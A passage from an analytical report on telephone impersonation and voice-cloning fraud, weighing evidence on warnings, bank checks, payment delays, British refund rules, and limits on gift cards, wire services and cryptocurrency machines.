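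Nearly all the victims in Shiga's police survey already knew about special fraud, though usually not the method used on them, so campaigns may have taught them the name of the crime but not how to recognise it. But the survey covered only victims, so we can't tell whether the same knowledge protected other people.

Kubilay and colleagues, who studied scam education in Kenya, argue for measuring how well people identify fraud attempts and how confident they are in doing so, since victims often don't report losses or even recognise them. Testing identification is sensible, but confidence is a risky goal for telephone impersonation fraud. According to *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, before the fraud, victims had been more confident than non-victims that nobody would scam them. A campaign that made people feel safe could therefore score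 well on confidence while leaving them more vulnerable to fraud.

### What warnings cost and what they are worth

Warnings can make people distrust genuine calls. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, the text lesson immediately lowered interest in a legitimate investment from 5.14 to 4.51, a drop about a quarter as large as the one for fraudulent investments. A mother who has learned to treat every call for help as a scam could leave her daughter stranded, which may matter much more than a missed investment. Advice to call back avoids most of this harm because it delays help for a real daughter by only a few minutes.

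Official warnings are also awkward when fraudsters pose as officials. An anti-fraud expert at the Danish bank pointed out that most campaigns tell people not to trust callers who claim to be from the police or a bank, and that "there is something weird about the police or a bank promoting that message". People who do whatever the police advise may also obey a caller pretending to be a police officer.

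Campaigns that portray victims as foolish can increase the blame they face. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, 43% of those who had refused to engage thought scam victims were gullible, and 29% of those who had lost money said victims were to blame. Shame can keep victims from asking for help. These campaigns may also be less effective as warnings, because readers who don't think of themselves as old or naive will conclude that the message is meant for somebody else. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited in the FTC's review, 83% thought others were more likely to be scammed than they were.

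Warnings cost very little and can work where no phone company or bank has control. A grandfather who remembers to hang up and call his granddaughter is protected even if the call comes through a messaging app or the scammer plans to send a courier for cash. Suppose 1 family in 2,000 falls for a distress call each year and loses $5,400, the amount Deborah Del Mastro lost. The average annual loss is then $2.70 per family. A message that reduced the risk by 10% for one month would save about two cents per family, which could cover the cost of sending it through a banking app.

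Personal training has to be more selective. On the same assumptions, a $5 phone call that halved the risk for a month would save an average family only 11 cents. It would pay for itself only among people with a yearly risk of about 1 in 45 or higher. People on a fraudster's call sheet may well face that risk, so it makes sense to offer them personal calls and send everyone else a short message.

### Which messages still work when the voice is cloned

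"Listen for a fake voice" is poor advice because people are bad at detecting fake voices and the cues become outdated as the software improves. It may also encourage a parent to pay when the voice sounds real. Even if longer practice made people better listeners, the training experiments above suggest they would need regular refreshers.

A warning that describes a scam's script still works when the caller uses a cloned voice, but not when the caller switches to a different script. Someone who knows the story about bail and a gag order can recognise it in any voice, but may not recognise a fake policeman who claims to be investigating their bank account. Describing tactics that many scripts share, such as demands for secrecy and urgent payment, should therefore protect people for longer than describing one story.

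The advice to "hang up and call back on a number you already have" does not depend on the caller's voice or script. But people who know the rule may not follow it, and the Danish bank's message included a version of it without any measurable benefit. The rule is probably hardest to follow when a caller threatens to kill a child if the person hangs up. Families and police could prepare people by explaining that callers who have kidnapped no one also make this threat.

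Experiments on warnings haven't kept pace with these calls. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes psychological research on prevention programmes as "just emerging". Researchers could compare the two pieces of advice using the cloned sister's call from Heiding and colleagues' survey, with which about 36% of participants said they would or might comply. They could teach one random group to listen for a fake voice and another to call back, give a third no advice, and play all three the same call a month later. With about 930 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 30%. They should also include real calls for help, because advice that stopped every clone would still fail if it made people ignore a real sister.

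Families can apply the most practical finding from AARP's research by rehearsing how to end a call. A daughter can ring her mother, pretend to need money, and have her mother hang up and ring back. Repeating this every few months would provide the reminder that most campaigns lack. It would also show the mother that her daughter won't be offended if she hangs up.

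## Bank checks, payment delays and refunds

A bank can stop a fraud even if the customer has forgotten every warning, because it judges the payment without hearing the call. A better voice clone therefore wouldn't change the evidence the bank uses. Suppose a caller uses a clone of a daughter's voice to persuade her mother to send £5,000. The mother's bank can see that she has never paid this account before and rarely sends anyone more than £200. The receiving bank may also see, for example, that a student opened the account last month, that £5,000 is the largest sum the account has ever received, and that someone is already trying to send the money on.

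The caller can coach the mother to answer her own bank's questions, but this doesn't help him with the receiving bank, which doesn't ask her any.

### Questions at the counter

Japanese tellers ask older customers what a large withdrawal is for, often with a checklist. They may suggest a cheque instead of cash, or call the police to the branch. The tellers' questions were one of several measures in the 2009 campaign, so that year's fall in losses doesn't show how effective the questions were.

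In a 2019 trial in the United States, Virginia Tech researchers evaluated BankSafe, an AARP course that teaches bank employees to recognise signs that someone is exploiting an older customer and to step in. Trained staff reported about four times as many suspicious incidents as an untrained control group and saved about 16 times as much money. The average incident they reported therefore saved about four times as much, so a few large cases may account for much of the difference. Trained staff also reported their own savings, just after being taught to notice and report exploitation. The trial is good evidence that training changes what staff do, but it didn't measure whether the banks' customers lost less money overall, and it covered theft by relatives and carers as well as phone fraud.

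Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a fraud make an emergency call to the police, who can come to the branch while the customer is still there. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, credits the scheme with preventing losses of £58.8 million in 2025, or about £4,900 for each of the 12,034 calls staff made. Those calls led to 136 arrests, about one for every 88 calls. Prevented losses were similar in 2023, at £54.7 million, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*.

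Such totals can be too high, because some customers would have changed their minds anyway and others may go home and pay online. They can also be too low, because stopping the first payment may prevent later ones. British victims of callers posing as police or bank staff made about three payments per case in 2025.

In one case from April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. An employee called the police, who stopped the van and arrested the two people in it. A caller faking a kidnapping from abroad would not be waiting outside, so the most the police could do at the branch would be to persuade the customer not to pay.

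### When victims pay online

Victims of special fraud in Japan no longer need a teller to send money, and online transfers account for 80% of losses, according to Jiji Press' *226 Ransomware Attacks Reported in Japan in 2025* (2026). If that share applies to all of the ¥142.3 billion lost in 2025, victims lost about ¥114 billion online and ¥28 billion by every other route. Total losses by all routes in 2021 were also about ¥28 billion. Online transfers could therefore account for nearly all the growth since then, with little increase in losses through counters, cash machines and couriers.

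This fits the idea that tellers still stop many frauds and that callers now avoid them. But the main script changed at the same time, and the fake police officers reach many younger victims who might never have gone to a branch. The national totals can't separate the effects of the new script and the new payment route. Comparing victims of the same script who did and didn't use online banking would be more informative, though the two groups would also differ in age and wealth.

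In Britain, the growth in authorised payment fraud has come through mobile banking. The table uses UK Finance's figures for all types of this fraud, including fake investments and goods that never arrive.

| How the victim paid | Loss in 2020 (£ million) | Loss in 2025 (£ million) | Average payment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a branch | 43.6 | 35.8 | £6,770 |
| Internet banking | 262.5 | 218.5 | £2,180 |
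| Telephone banking | 17.8 | 20.3 | £5,570 |
| Mobile banking | 96.9 | 301.8 | £735 |
| All channels | 420.7 | 576.4 | £1,110 |

Losses at branches fell by 18% over five years. The Banking Protocol may have contributed, but people also use branches less. Stopping every remaining branch fraud in 2025 would have reduced total losses by only 6%.

Banks also can't reproduce the teller's conversation for every online payment. Victims made 5,289 fraudulent payments at branches in 2025 and more than 410,000 through mobile apps. Legitimate payments far outnumber these, so banks have to use software to choose which customers to question. Some British banks now have specialist teams who ring those customers and try to talk them out of the payment, which bank staff call "breaking the spell".

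### Limits and delays that need no questions

A limit on transfers can protect someone who doesn't suspect anything. In one Japanese fraud, the caller promises an older person a refund of medical costs or insurance premiums, then tells them which buttons to press at a cash machine. Pressing them sends money to the caller instead. From about 2016, many Japanese banks cut the cash-machine transfer limit, often to zero, for customers over about 70 who had not made such a transfer for years. This inconveniences those customers little, because they weren't using the service.

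Police recorded about 3,700 refund frauds in 2016, 1,900 in 2018 and 4,000 in 2021. The initial drop suggests that the limits helped, and the later rise suggests that callers found people or machines the limits didn't cover. Anyone just below the age threshold was an obvious target. Banks introduced their limits at different times, so comparing customers of early and late adopters would have been a better test than the national count.

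Since 2012, South Korea has made people who receive a large transfer wait before withdrawing the money from a cash machine. The wait was originally ten minutes for transfers of at least ₩3 million. In 2015 it became 30 minutes, and the threshold fell to ₩1 million, roughly $700. The money still arrives immediately, so a seller can see that a buyer has paid, but the delay gives a fraud victim time to call the bank before a mule can withdraw the money.

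Losses by bank transfer fell by about a fifth in 2016, the first full year of the longer wait, and then more than tripled by 2019. The delay may have limited those losses, but it didn't stop them from growing. A ring can ask for several payments below the threshold, keep the victim on the phone until the wait is over, or send someone to collect cash in person.

British banks can hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), one payment company reported losses about half of what it had forecast after it introduced holds along with new detection software, warnings and closer checks on incoming money. This is weak evidence that holds reduce losses, because the company made all these changes together and its forecast could have been too pessimistic.

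Another British check, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banks began introducing it in 2020. Losses to callers posing as police or bank staff then fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks the likely causes are advertising campaigns and warnings shown during payment, but phone companies also began blocking false numbers in this period.

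The bank's check that the payee's name matches the account is most useful against a caller who says the money is going to a particular person or organisation, such as the victim's bank. It does little against a fake kidnapper, who can give the real name of the mule whose account will receive the money. The victim enters that name, the bank confirms that it matches, and the victim has no reason to find a stranger's name suspicious.

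### Freezing the victim's own account

Some victims still believe the caller after bank staff, police and their own children have told them it's a fraud. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict these victims' accounts and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times.

The police have rarely used this power. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), records 12 orders by mid-February 2026. Police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay. Two had run out after reaching the maximum number of extensions, and nine were still in force. The two that ran out show a weakness in the law, because about six months is not always long enough for the police to be satisfied that a victim is safe.

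The orders can't explain much of the fall in Singapore's scam losses. Even if each of the 12 had saved S$500,000, the total would be S$6 million, less than 1% of the S$913.1 million that victims lost in 2025. The orders may mainly help a few people who would otherwise lose everything, and perhaps families who can mention the power to issue them when they argue with a relative.

Other interventions were much larger. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, police and their partners helped victims avoid at least S$348 million in losses that year. Project A.S.T.R.O., in which police and banks use software to find likely victims and text them, accounted for most of that amount. Police also froze S$140.5 million that victims had already sent.

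These figures give a rough value for *s*, the share of money that others stop or recover, in the earlier formula for a ring's return. If victims would otherwise have sent the entire S$348 million, *s* was about 39%. The earlier example started with nothing stopped, and stopping half the money cancelled the effect of a clone that doubled the number of people who paid. Singapore would have to raise *s* from 39% to about 69% to cancel the same doubling. The 39% is probably too high, because some of the people who received a text would have stopped without it.

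Total scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in 2025, and by the same percentage year on year in the first half of 2026. Losses to callers posing as officials rose by 60.5% in 2025, to S$242.9 million. In the first half of 2026 they were S$90.8 million, almost a third less than a year before, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). During 2025 and 2026, the major banks added checks on large withdrawals from accounts with high balances and began showing customers in their apps when a call really came from the bank. Phone companies also blocked many calls in this period, so the bank measures are only one possible cause of the fall.

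Scams in which the caller poses as a friend more closely resemble those that use a fake relative, and losses to them fell faster. Victims in Singapore lost S$13.6 million to them in 2024, S$4.7 million in 2025 and about S$818,000 in the first half of 2026. If cloned voices were making this fraud much more profitable there, losses should have risen. But a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice would probably be counted in a different category.

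### Who pays under Britain's refund rules

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. The customer's own bank normally pays within five business days and claims half from the company that received the money. Before this requirement, many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% at other companies.

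The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities. They apply to Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers within seconds, and to CHAPS, which people mainly use for very large payments. The table shows what the rules mean for a parent who pays a supposed kidnapper.

| Rule | Effect on the parent |
|---|---|
| The sending and receiving companies each pay half | She claims from her own bank and doesn't have to find the other one |
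| The limit is £85,000 per claim | Her bank must refund the whole of a typical ransom, less any deduction |
| A bank may deduct up to £100 | She may lose £100, which matters most if the ransom was small |
| A bank can refuse a customer who took too little care | It may argue that she ignored a specific warning |
| Neither the deduction nor the duty of care applies if vulnerability left her less able to protect herself | Her bank may have to decide how her fear affected her |
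| Both accounts must be in Britain | She has no right to a refund for a transfer to Mexico |
| The money must leave by bank transfer | She has no right to a refund for cash or gift cards |

The rules also exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Victims have 13 months to claim, which is plenty of time for victims of a fake kidnapping but may be too short for victims of a fake investment.

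The £85,000 limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full, according to Frontier Economics. The limit matters most to people who lose their life savings to a fake police officer.

By 31 March 2026, victims had received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Companies settled 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected 3% because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

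A victim's overall chance of a refund is lower than 88%, because that figure leaves out claims that companies judge ineligible. Frontier Economics found that the share of all confirmed losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across companies, partly because they record claims differently. One company rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of care by the customer, while others rejected none on that ground. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on changes to begin in December 2026.

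### Whether refunds reduced fraud

Refunds can reduce fraud only by making banks try harder to prevent it. That incentive changed most for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing when a fraudster used one of their accounts.

Frontier Economics, working for the regulator, estimated that losses through Faster Payments were 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in the last nine months of 2023, after allowing for seasonal changes. The reduction is about £73 million a year. The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group.

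UK Finance, the banks' trade body, argues that refunds aren't stopping fraud, and its figures show losses to authorised payment fraud rising by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics counts frauds by payment date and includes only those reported within six months, whereas UK Finance counts them by the date the bank closed the case. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report them, so many cases closed in 2025 probably began before the refund rules took effect.

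That explains part of the disagreement. But UK Finance's loss totals, excluding investment scams, rose slightly from £351.9 million in 2023 to £354.9 million in 2025. Those totals also include businesses and payments abroad. Losses on payments abroad rose from £25.9 million to £69.6 million over the same period, which could mean that criminals moved some fraud to accounts outside the rules. The 21% estimate is therefore more convincing for domestic transfers than for British fraud as a whole.

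Differences between companies provide better evidence that the rules mattered. The five companies that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%, and some didn't reduce it. We would expect this pattern if liability drove the improvement, because the first group had the most to lose. Some of this difference would have happened anyway, since companies with an unusually bad year tend to have a more ordinary one next. But several companies said in interviews that the new liability had made them invest, and one called it "the main driver behind the investment".

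The benefits may not be much larger than the costs. Frontier Economics puts the companies' extra spending at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rules also caused the whole rise in fraud through payments abroad, and prevented as much of the fraud that takes longer to come to light as the early reports suggest, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. These figures don't include distress that victims avoided, or any growth in fraud that the rules prevented.

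Most of the fall in losses to fake police and bank staff came before October 2024, so refunds can't have caused it, although some companies prepared early. UK Finance has no separate category for fake relatives or kidnappers, so these figures don't show what happened to voice-cloning extortion.

### Payments made under threat

The British definition covers a customer who is "manipulated, deceived or persuaded" into paying someone they didn't intend to pay, or for a purpose they didn't intend. It doesn't mention threats. A mother who pays a fake kidnapper should still qualify on this wording, because the caller deceived her into paying to free a daughter nobody was holding.

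A payment made under a real threat is harder to fit into the definition, because someone who pays a real kidnapper, or a blackmailer who has real photos, may know whom they are paying and why. A parent's claim for a refund may therefore be stronger if the kidnapping was fake, which is usually easy to prove once the parent reaches the child.

American law gives much less protection. It limits a customer's losses when someone else makes an electronic transfer from their account without permission. If the customer makes the transfer because of a lie, the law usually treats it as authorised. The official commentary makes an exception for force, but its example is a customer forced to withdraw money at a cash machine, and it doesn't say whether a threat over the phone would count. Most bank wire transfers fall under different rules that don't offer this protection.

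US banks can refund customers voluntarily, but a parent can't rely on that. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that Britain is the only country that requires refunds for authorised payment fraud. Even the British rules wouldn't have covered Deborah Del Mastro's losses, because she and her husband sent money to Mexico from shop counters.

### Honest payments, coached customers and careless ones

Bank checks inevitably stop honest payments too. After the refund rules began, about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments was fraudulent. If a bank held 1% of the money, including half the fraud, it would hold about £170 in honest payments for every £1 of fraud. These rates are hypothetical, but fraud is so rare that even a much better system would mostly hold honest payments.

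A short delay is a nuisance for most customers, but if a customer's daughter really has been in an accident abroad, it could mean that a hospital doesn't treat her. Banks can reduce the harm by ringing the customer quickly and offering to pay a hospital or lawyer whose details the bank has looked up itself. Frontier Economics found that checks had increased friction, mainly for riskier payments, but found no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less. Overall use is little evidence of how checks affect the rare customer with a genuine emergency.

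Coaching is a more serious problem for checks that depend on the customer's answers. UK Finance describes callers who pose as police and ask the victim to help investigate fraud at their own bank branch. The victim then has a reason to lie to the teller, and may take the teller's concern as proof that the story is true. In a fake kidnapping, a mother who thinks that telling anyone will get her daughter killed will probably lie without much coaching.

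Banks can rely more on information that the customer doesn't control. British banks have tested mobile network data that can indicate whether a customer is on the phone while making a payment. A long call doesn't prove fraud, but it gives a bank good reason to hold a large payment to a new account that follows it. In Singapore, police gave selected banks lists of accounts that they had linked to scams. For every account on those lists, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Closing such accounts removes places where a ring can receive money, whatever the victim tells the bank.

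The other common fear was that refunds would make people careless. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. Companies rarely refuse refunds for carelessness, but this is weak evidence, because they told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt the fear. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, and the rules couldn't have made the others careless. This could change as more people learn about the rules.

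Carelessness also seems unlikely to matter much in a distress call. A mother who believes a kidnapper has her daughter isn't thinking about whether she will get the money back. Knowing about refunds might make it slightly easier for her to pay, but it might also encourage her to report the fraud quickly, while the bank can still freeze the money. In Britain, sending companies recovered only 16% of the money in eligible claims, so faster reporting could help.

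### When the caller wants the money within minutes

Bank measures should keep working against voice clones to the extent that they rely on payment data. Clones may make some frauds easier for banks to spot. If clones persuade people who would previously have hung up, more people will send unusual sums to new accounts, and the receiving banks will have more payments from which to recognise mule accounts.

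Urgency is a bigger problem, because checks that rely on a calm customer don't work here. A transfer through Faster Payments can reach a mule's account in seconds, and the mule can send it on before anyone looks at it. The mother's bank may try to ring her about the payment, but she is on the phone with the kidnapper, who has told her not to answer other calls. The bank also shows her an on-screen warning to stop and think, but she believes she has no time.

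An automatic hold works even when a mother is desperate to pay. But if the caller demands proof of payment and her bank won't release the money, she may believe the bank is about to get her daughter killed. A delay at the receiving account avoids some of this fear because her screen shows that she has sent the money. She can truthfully tell the caller she has paid, even though the money mule can't withdraw it yet.

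To work, a payment delay must last longer than the call. The mother whose son John was at a football game spent 20 minutes on the phone, so a 30-minute delay would have given her ten minutes to contact the bank after she learned he was safe. Del Mastro's call lasted about five and a half hours. A mule could have withdrawn her first payment long before she reached her daughter, so only a delay lasting most of a day would have helped. Delaying every payment to a new payee for that long would annoy many people, but banks could delay only payments to accounts that look like a mule's.

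Small ransoms are also hard for banks to notice. Virtual kidnappers have often asked for $2,000 or less, and Del Mastro and her husband sent $5,400 in four payments. Many families pay that much for rent or car repairs. But when a fake police officer asks for someone's entire savings, almost any system should flag the payment as unusual. Bank checks are therefore likely to save more money from callers posing as officials than from voice-cloning extortionists, even though the checks don't depend on the caller's voice in either case.

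A caller who learns that the bank has held a transfer can stay on the line and tell the mother to withdraw cash instead. She may have withdrawn several thousand pounds before the bank's fraud team tries her number again.

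## Payment channels outside the banks

A mother who has withdrawn several thousand pounds still has to get the cash to the caller. American victims have mostly wired money through a company such as Western Union, bought gift cards and read out the codes, handed cash to a courier, or fed it into a cryptocurrency machine. The machine takes banknotes and sends digital money to an online wallet that the caller controls.

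| Channel | When the caller gets the money | Chance of recovery | Identity checks | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire service | within minutes, once an accomplice collects it at a counter | good before collection, poor afterwards | usually ID at both ends, but accomplices use false papers or dishonest agents | counter clerk, the company's fraud team |
| Gift or prepaid card | seconds after the victim reads out the code | only the unspent balance, if the card company freezes it in time | usually none | cashier, card company |
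| Courier | the same day or the next | poor unless police catch the courier | none | bank teller, driver, neighbour, police |
| Cryptocurrency machine | usually within minutes | nobody can reverse the transfer, but the operator can pay a refund | vary by state and operator | bank teller, shop staff, operator |

Bitcoin ATMs let callers take large sums without sending anyone to collect the cash. The FTC's *Bitcoin ATMs* (2024) describes how a caller tells the victim to withdraw cash from their bank and take it to a nearby machine, often a specific one. The caller texts a QR code, and when the victim scans it at the machine, the money goes into the caller's wallet. In the first half of 2024, the median reported loss at these machines was $10,000, compared with $447 for fraud generally. About 86% of the people who reported such losses described fake officials, businesses or technical support,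 so few of them can have been paying for a supposed relative.

### What Americans report paying with

The table gives rounded figures from the FTC's annual data books.

| Reported loss ($ million) | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift and reload cards | 78 | 120 | 230 | 210 |
| Cryptocurrency | about 10 | 130 | 750 | 1,400 |
| Bank transfers and payments | not separate | 310 | 760 | 2,100 |
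| All fraud | 1,500 | 3,300 | 5,800 | 12,500 |

Callers switching from gift cards to cryptocurrency can explain little of the rise in cryptocurrency losses. Between 2021 and 2024, annual gift-card losses fell by about $20 million, while cryptocurrency losses rose by $650 million. Even if that entire $20 million had moved to cryptocurrency, it would explain about 3% of the increase. Fake investments account for much of the rest, and they are a different fraud, often run by different people.

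Gift cards look less important when measured by dollars lost than by number of victims. About one in four people who reported losing money to fraud in 2021 had paid with them, according to the FTC's *Scammers prefer gift cards, but not just any card will do* (2021). Fraud victims lost at least $65 million through cryptocurrency machines in the first half of 2024, perhaps a tenth of all cryptocurrency losses. The FTC finds these cases by searching victims' written accounts for keywords, so it misses anyone who didn't mention a machine.

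### Settlements with the wire companies

MoneyGram paid $18 million in 2009 to settle FTC charges, and agreed to warn customers and to train and monitor its agents. In January 2017 Western Union forfeited $586 million, admitted aiding wire fraud, and agreed to block transfers to people named in fraud reports. MoneyGram paid another $125 million in November 2018 for breaking its earlier promises, and agreed to block reported recipients within two days and to require ID for every transfer.

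Wire losses reported to the FTC rose from $333 million in 2017 to $439 million in 2019. Total losses roughly doubled, from $905 million to $1.9 billion, so the wire share fell from 37% to 23%. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the settlements, because the wire totals for those years seem to include wires sent by banks. In its case against Western Union, the FTC cited complaints totaling $633 million over almost 12 years, or about $54 million a year, a small part of the wire total.

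A breakdown at MoneyGram is better evidence that blocking works. From April 2015 to October 2016, its new fraud software failed to stop many suspicious transfers, including some to recipients the company had already blocked. US prosecutors put the additional fraud at at least $125 million, or nearly $7 million a month. Working software had presumably been keeping that much out of MoneyGram's network. Some callers might have collected through a competitor if MoneyGram had blocked their transfers, so the breakdown probably added less than that to total fraud.

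Blocking known recipients does little for the first victim to pay a particular recipient. Deborah Del Mastro and her husband sent all four transfers in one afternoon, so a two-day deadline would have come too late to help them.

### Refillable cards and gift cards

In November 2014, a woman in Mississippi read 21 serial numbers from prepaid card refills to a fake tax agent. Shops sold these refill codes, such as Green Dot's MoneyPak, and anyone who knew the number could load the money onto a prepaid card. Green Dot had announced in July 2014 that it would withdraw the codes, and it did so by early 2015. Other companies made similar changes. Customers then had to swipe the card itself at the till, so a fraudster could no longer load the money using only a number heard over the phone.

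By 2016 fake tax agents were asking for iTunes gift cards instead of refill codes. This is the most convincing case of displacement among the American controls, because the callers kept the same script and replaced one code with another. The FTC's figures can't show how large the shift was, since they put refill codes and gift cards in one category. Losses in that category doubled from $20 million in 2015 to $40 million in 2017, while total reported losses also rose. A switch from refill codes to gift cards would have left the category's total unchanged, so either fraud was growing or callers were also switching from other payment channels. The 2015 figure may be low because refill codes had just become unavailable.

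In November 2018, Walmart, Target and Best Buy agreed with the attorneys general of New York and Pennsylvania to lower the maximum value of their gift cards, in some cases to $500, stop customers from using store gift cards to buy other gift cards, and train staff. Reported losses on gift and reload cards still rose by about 32% in 2019, to $103 million, while all fraud losses rose by about 28%. Card losses might have risen faster without the limits, but these totals give no evidence of that. In the first nine months of 2021, victims reported losing $35 million on Target cards, more than on any other brand.

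A limit on the value of each gift card is easy to get around, because a frightened parent can buy four $500 cards as easily as one $2,000 card. The limit helps mainly if the number of cards prompts a cashier to ask what they are for. Warnings beside the card rack have the same weakness as other warnings, and no one seems to have compared losses at shops with and without them.

### Limits on cryptocurrency machines

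Since January 2024, California has limited customers at virtual currency kiosks to $1,000 a day per operator. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Report On Virtual Currency Kiosks Pursuant to 8 V.S.A. § 2577(g)* (2025) includes a court declaration by Anthony Moore, a Los Angeles detective who examined one operator's transactions with software that links wallets to known crimes. Payments attributed to scams and fraud fell 99%, from $359,280 in the first quarter of 2023 to $3,432 in the first quarter of 2024.

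That drop is probably exaggerated. Analysts can link a wallet to fraud only after somebody has reported or investigated the fraud. They had at least a year to identify the wallets used in early 2023, but Moore signed his declaration only three weeks after the 2024 quarter ended. He was also supporting the state in a lawsuit brought by machine operators. His figures suggest that the limit reduced fraud at these machines, but they don't measure what Californians paid callers in other ways.

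Vermont introduced a $1,000 daily limit for cryptocurrency machines on 1 July 2024, along with a cap on fees and a one-year halt to new machines. The number of machines fell from about 56, some of them unapproved, to three. Transactions at licensed operators fell by over 96% in one quarter. This drop shows the effect of losing nearly all the machines, not of the limit alone, and it includes honest purchases as well as fraud. The attorney general's consumer office had received only 45 reports of cryptocurrency fraud in three years, at least 14 of them involving machines. With so few reports, even a large change in total losses would be hard to detect.

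The evidence for more recent laws has similar gaps. Wisconsin's $1,000 limit took effect in April 2026, and officials there credit it with reducing complaints, according to Wisconsin Watch's *How much is Wisconsin's crypto ATM law limiting scams?* (2026). *Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs goes into effect* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Minnesota went further, banning the machines from 1 August and requiring their removal by the end of the year.

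Reported losses at bitcoin ATMs nationwide rose 58%, from $246 million in 2024 to $389 million in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). All losses reported to the FBI rose 26%. Many states had no limits on the machines and several laws began partway through 2025, so the increase doesn't show that the limits failed. Axios' *States crack down on bitcoin ATMs as scams surge* (2025) lists five states that passed laws that year, and one of those laws didn't take effect until November.

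Callers can also get around a limit. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation warns that they can send victims to several operators, to another state, or back to the same machine day after day. Regulators elsewhere told the department about criminals using several accounts under different names. Operators argue that spreading payments makes fraud harder for each of them to spot and keeps transactions below the $2,000 threshold for reporting suspicious ones. This is plausible, but the department knew of no police force or regulator that shared the concern.

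### Telling displacement from a real reduction

Suppose callers posing as relatives take $10 million a year in one state, $4 million of it through machines. The state then bans the machines, and those losses disappear. If losses through gift cards, couriers and transfers rise from $6 million to $10 million, the ban has moved the fraud without reducing it. If they rise to only $7 million, the ban has prevented $3 million in losses and displaced $1 million. A state that counts only machine complaints would report the same success in either case.

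No one seems to have measured how much fraud any of these controls prevented rather than displaced. Refill codes gave way to gift cards, and Japanese callers moved from bank transfers to collecting cash and cards at the door, so some callers certainly do switch methods. But neither record includes the number of callers who failed to adapt, and the general growth in fraud hides any effect of the controls in the American totals.

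States adopted their crypto ATM laws at different times, so researchers could test whether the laws reduce total losses to phone impersonation. They could compare losses before and after each law, in states with and without one, and look separately at counties near state borders. In July 2026 a congressman asked FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes agency, to examine whether states with bans have fewer scams, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target crypto ATM scams* (2026).

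### How callers posing as relatives and kidnappers collect

Gift cards were the most commonly reported payment method among older Americans who lost money to someone posing as a friend or relative in 2023, according to the FTC. In the first half of 2024, victims of all ages lost the most money through bank transfers, followed by cryptocurrency. These figures cover scams by text message as well as by call. Police in Wyoming told AARP that grandparent-scam callers now also send people to cryptocurrency machines.

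Family-emergency rings also collect large sums in cash. In December 2018 the FTC warned that older victims were mailing cash, sometimes hidden between magazine pages, and losing a median of $9,000. The mailings began before the retailers lowered their gift-card limits, so the lower limits can't have caused them. The rings that US prosecutors charged over calls from Montreal and the Dominican Republic sent couriers to victims' homes. Callers posing as officials also send couriers, and some ask for gold, according to the FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025). The FBI counted more than $55 million in losses involving couriers between May and December 2023, mostly from scams in which callers posed as officials or technical support.

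Fake kidnappers have mostly kept asking for small transfers, as in Del Mastro's case. A prisoner in Mexico who asks for $1,100 can't afford to send someone across an American city to collect the cash.

### What people along the route can do

A shop assistant may be the only person who sees the victim during the call. If a mother is on the phone with someone claiming to have kidnapped her daughter, asking her aloud "Is this a scam?" is risky, because the caller can tell her to leave or threaten her daughter. A printed card could more safely ask, "Has someone on the phone told you to pay? Nod and we'll ring your family." The assistant can then call the daughter from the shop's phone while the mother keeps the caller talking. Shops could show the printed card only to customers who are on the phone while buying several high-value gift cards or wiring money abroad, so that most people buying presents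 aren't questioned.

Staff will do this only if their employer wants them to. In a 2022 lawsuit over wire transfers, the FTC alleged that Walmart had at one time instructed employees to complete transactions they suspected were fraudulent. Walmart settled for $10 million in 2025.

Drivers who collect the money may not know what they are carrying. In March 2024 an 81-year-old man in Ohio shot and killed an Uber driver whom scammers had sent to his house to pick up a package. He apparently believed she was part of the plot. A driver who finds a frightened older person with a sealed parcel for a stranger can refuse it, leave and call the police. The person inside should keep the door shut and also call the police, because the courier may be dangerous or innocent.

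Machine operators can do more because they control the transaction. Connecticut requires them to speak by phone with new customers over 60 before a first purchase. It also requires a receipt with the account holder's name, and regulators have heard of victims who first realised they had been scammed when they saw a stranger's name on the receipt. The FTC found that callers prefer some operators to others and that these preferences change, perhaps because operators differ in how well they prevent fraud. If so, callers may respond to strict checks at one company by sending victims to another company's machines, which is an argument for applying the checks to all operators.

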